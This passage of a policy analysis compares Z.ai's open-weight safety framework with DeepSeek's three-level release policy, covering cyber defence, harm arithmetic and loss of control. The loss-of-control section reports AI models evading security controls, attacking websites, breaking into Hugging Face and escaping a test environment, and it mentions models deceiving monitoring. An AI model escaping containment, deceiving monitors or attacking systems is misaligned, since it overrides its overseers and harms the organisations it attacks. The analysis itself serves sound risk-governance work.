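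The most direct benefit for safety is in cyber defence. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Zhang says that attackers need to succeed only once, and that defenders hesitate to trust unreliable AI tools in the systems that most need protection. He cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

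One successful defence shows that open weights can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face also has unusual expertise in AI, whereas a small hospital would probably benefit from an open model only after a security company had built a product with it. That company could get vetted access to a hosted model instead. Restrictions do more harm to defenders that a vetting scheme would overlook, or that cannot send confidential data to someone else's server.

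Irreversibility makes the benefits last as well as the harms. If a release prevented more harm each month than it caused, its permanence would be an advantage. The argument for caution depends on the developer's uncertainty, as the same invented units show. Suppose a release is equally likely to prevent or to cause a net one unit of harm a month. Over 36 months, the average effect of publishing the weights would be zero. A developer that hosted the model instead could continue the service if it turned out well and stop after a month if it turned out badly. Even if hosting delivered only half the benefit, it would prevent 8.5 units of harm on average.

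The result changes if the developer has good evidence that its model is safe. If the release has a 95% chance of being beneficial, publishing prevents an average of 32.4 units of harm, compared with about 17 for the hosted service. Hosting a model that is almost certainly harmless gives up real benefits to avoid an unlikely loss. The framework's green zone and the exemption for models well below the frontier both fit this reasoning. Publication would look worse if the bad outcome were a pandemic instead of one unit of harm a month.

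### Loss of control: no evidence, but still a red line

The framework lists misuse and accidents as risks that open release increases, but not loss of control. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse, and that they will add it if such evidence appears. They still keep the general framework's red lines for loss of control, and a developer would have to suspend the release of any model that crossed one.

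This is a defensible description of the evidence. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their own models, which were not running from published weights, had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute but did not try to break into other companies' websites. That is evidence that an open model can escape a test, but not that publishing the weights made the escape more likely. The Fudan experiments on self-copying do not show this either, because they did not compare open models with hosted ones.

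However, Tse and colleagues did not ask for the same kind of evidence about misuse thresholds. They based much of their case for lowering those thresholds on the controls a developer loses after releasing the weights, and a developer would need the same controls to deal with a runaway model. They even mentioned that an open model's ability to deceive monitoring could spread to the many applications built on it, but they classed this as an accident risk. Their reasoning supports at least some extra caution about loss of control.

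Waiting for evidence is also a poor policy when the evidence may come from a release that nobody can reverse. Özcan and colleagues write that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". The same is true of escaped models, although a developer could look for evidence without publishing anything, by testing on a closed network whether defenders stop a runaway system more quickly when it depends on a hosted model than when it carries its own weights.

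The omission probably makes little difference for now, because existing models would struggle to pay for their computing power and avoid detection. It will matter more for a model that is close to a loss-of-control red line but has not crossed it. The argument for stricter thresholds on open weights covers only malicious use, so a developer could apply the same loss-of-control threshold to a model it publishes as to one it can switch off. The omission is convenient for Z.ai, although it may just reflect the state of the research.

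### DeepSeek's three levels

Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the framework by early December. Other Chinese developers were also becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. They link these steps to the government's draft export ban, which is at least as likely a cause as any safety framework.

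DeepSeek went further and wrote down its conditions for publishing weights, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. The policy, which appeared on 3 December, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes its three levels:

- **L1:** the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish its weights.
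- **L2:** the model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the global frontier. DeepSeek must check it against the red lines, apply strict protections and give explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model without safeguards and consider a staged release.
- **L3:** the model equals or exceeds the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show, and record internally, that the remaining risk is well short of the red lines.

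DeepSeek may have learned from Concordia AI. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), it had commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro independently, and the results came out on 25 November, eight days before the policy. The policy shares the framework's main point. At the two upper levels, DeepSeek must meet conditions that do not apply to a hosted service before it can publish weights. The policy also lists loss of control among the dangers DeepSeek must consider, with no exemption for open release.

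DeepSeek's levels are easier to apply than a holistic judgement, because a company can compare its test scores with named competitors' scores. But the levels move whenever someone publishes a stronger model. If DeepSeek released an L2 model that became the world's strongest open-weight model, a slightly weaker successor would count as L1 and could be released with few checks. A series of releases could therefore raise the permitted level of danger without any change in the policy.

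The limit at L3 is meant to be firmer because it depends on distance from the red lines, not on what competitors have done. DeepSeek has not given a figure for the distance it requires. An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees the policy. 程 reports that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's own management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.
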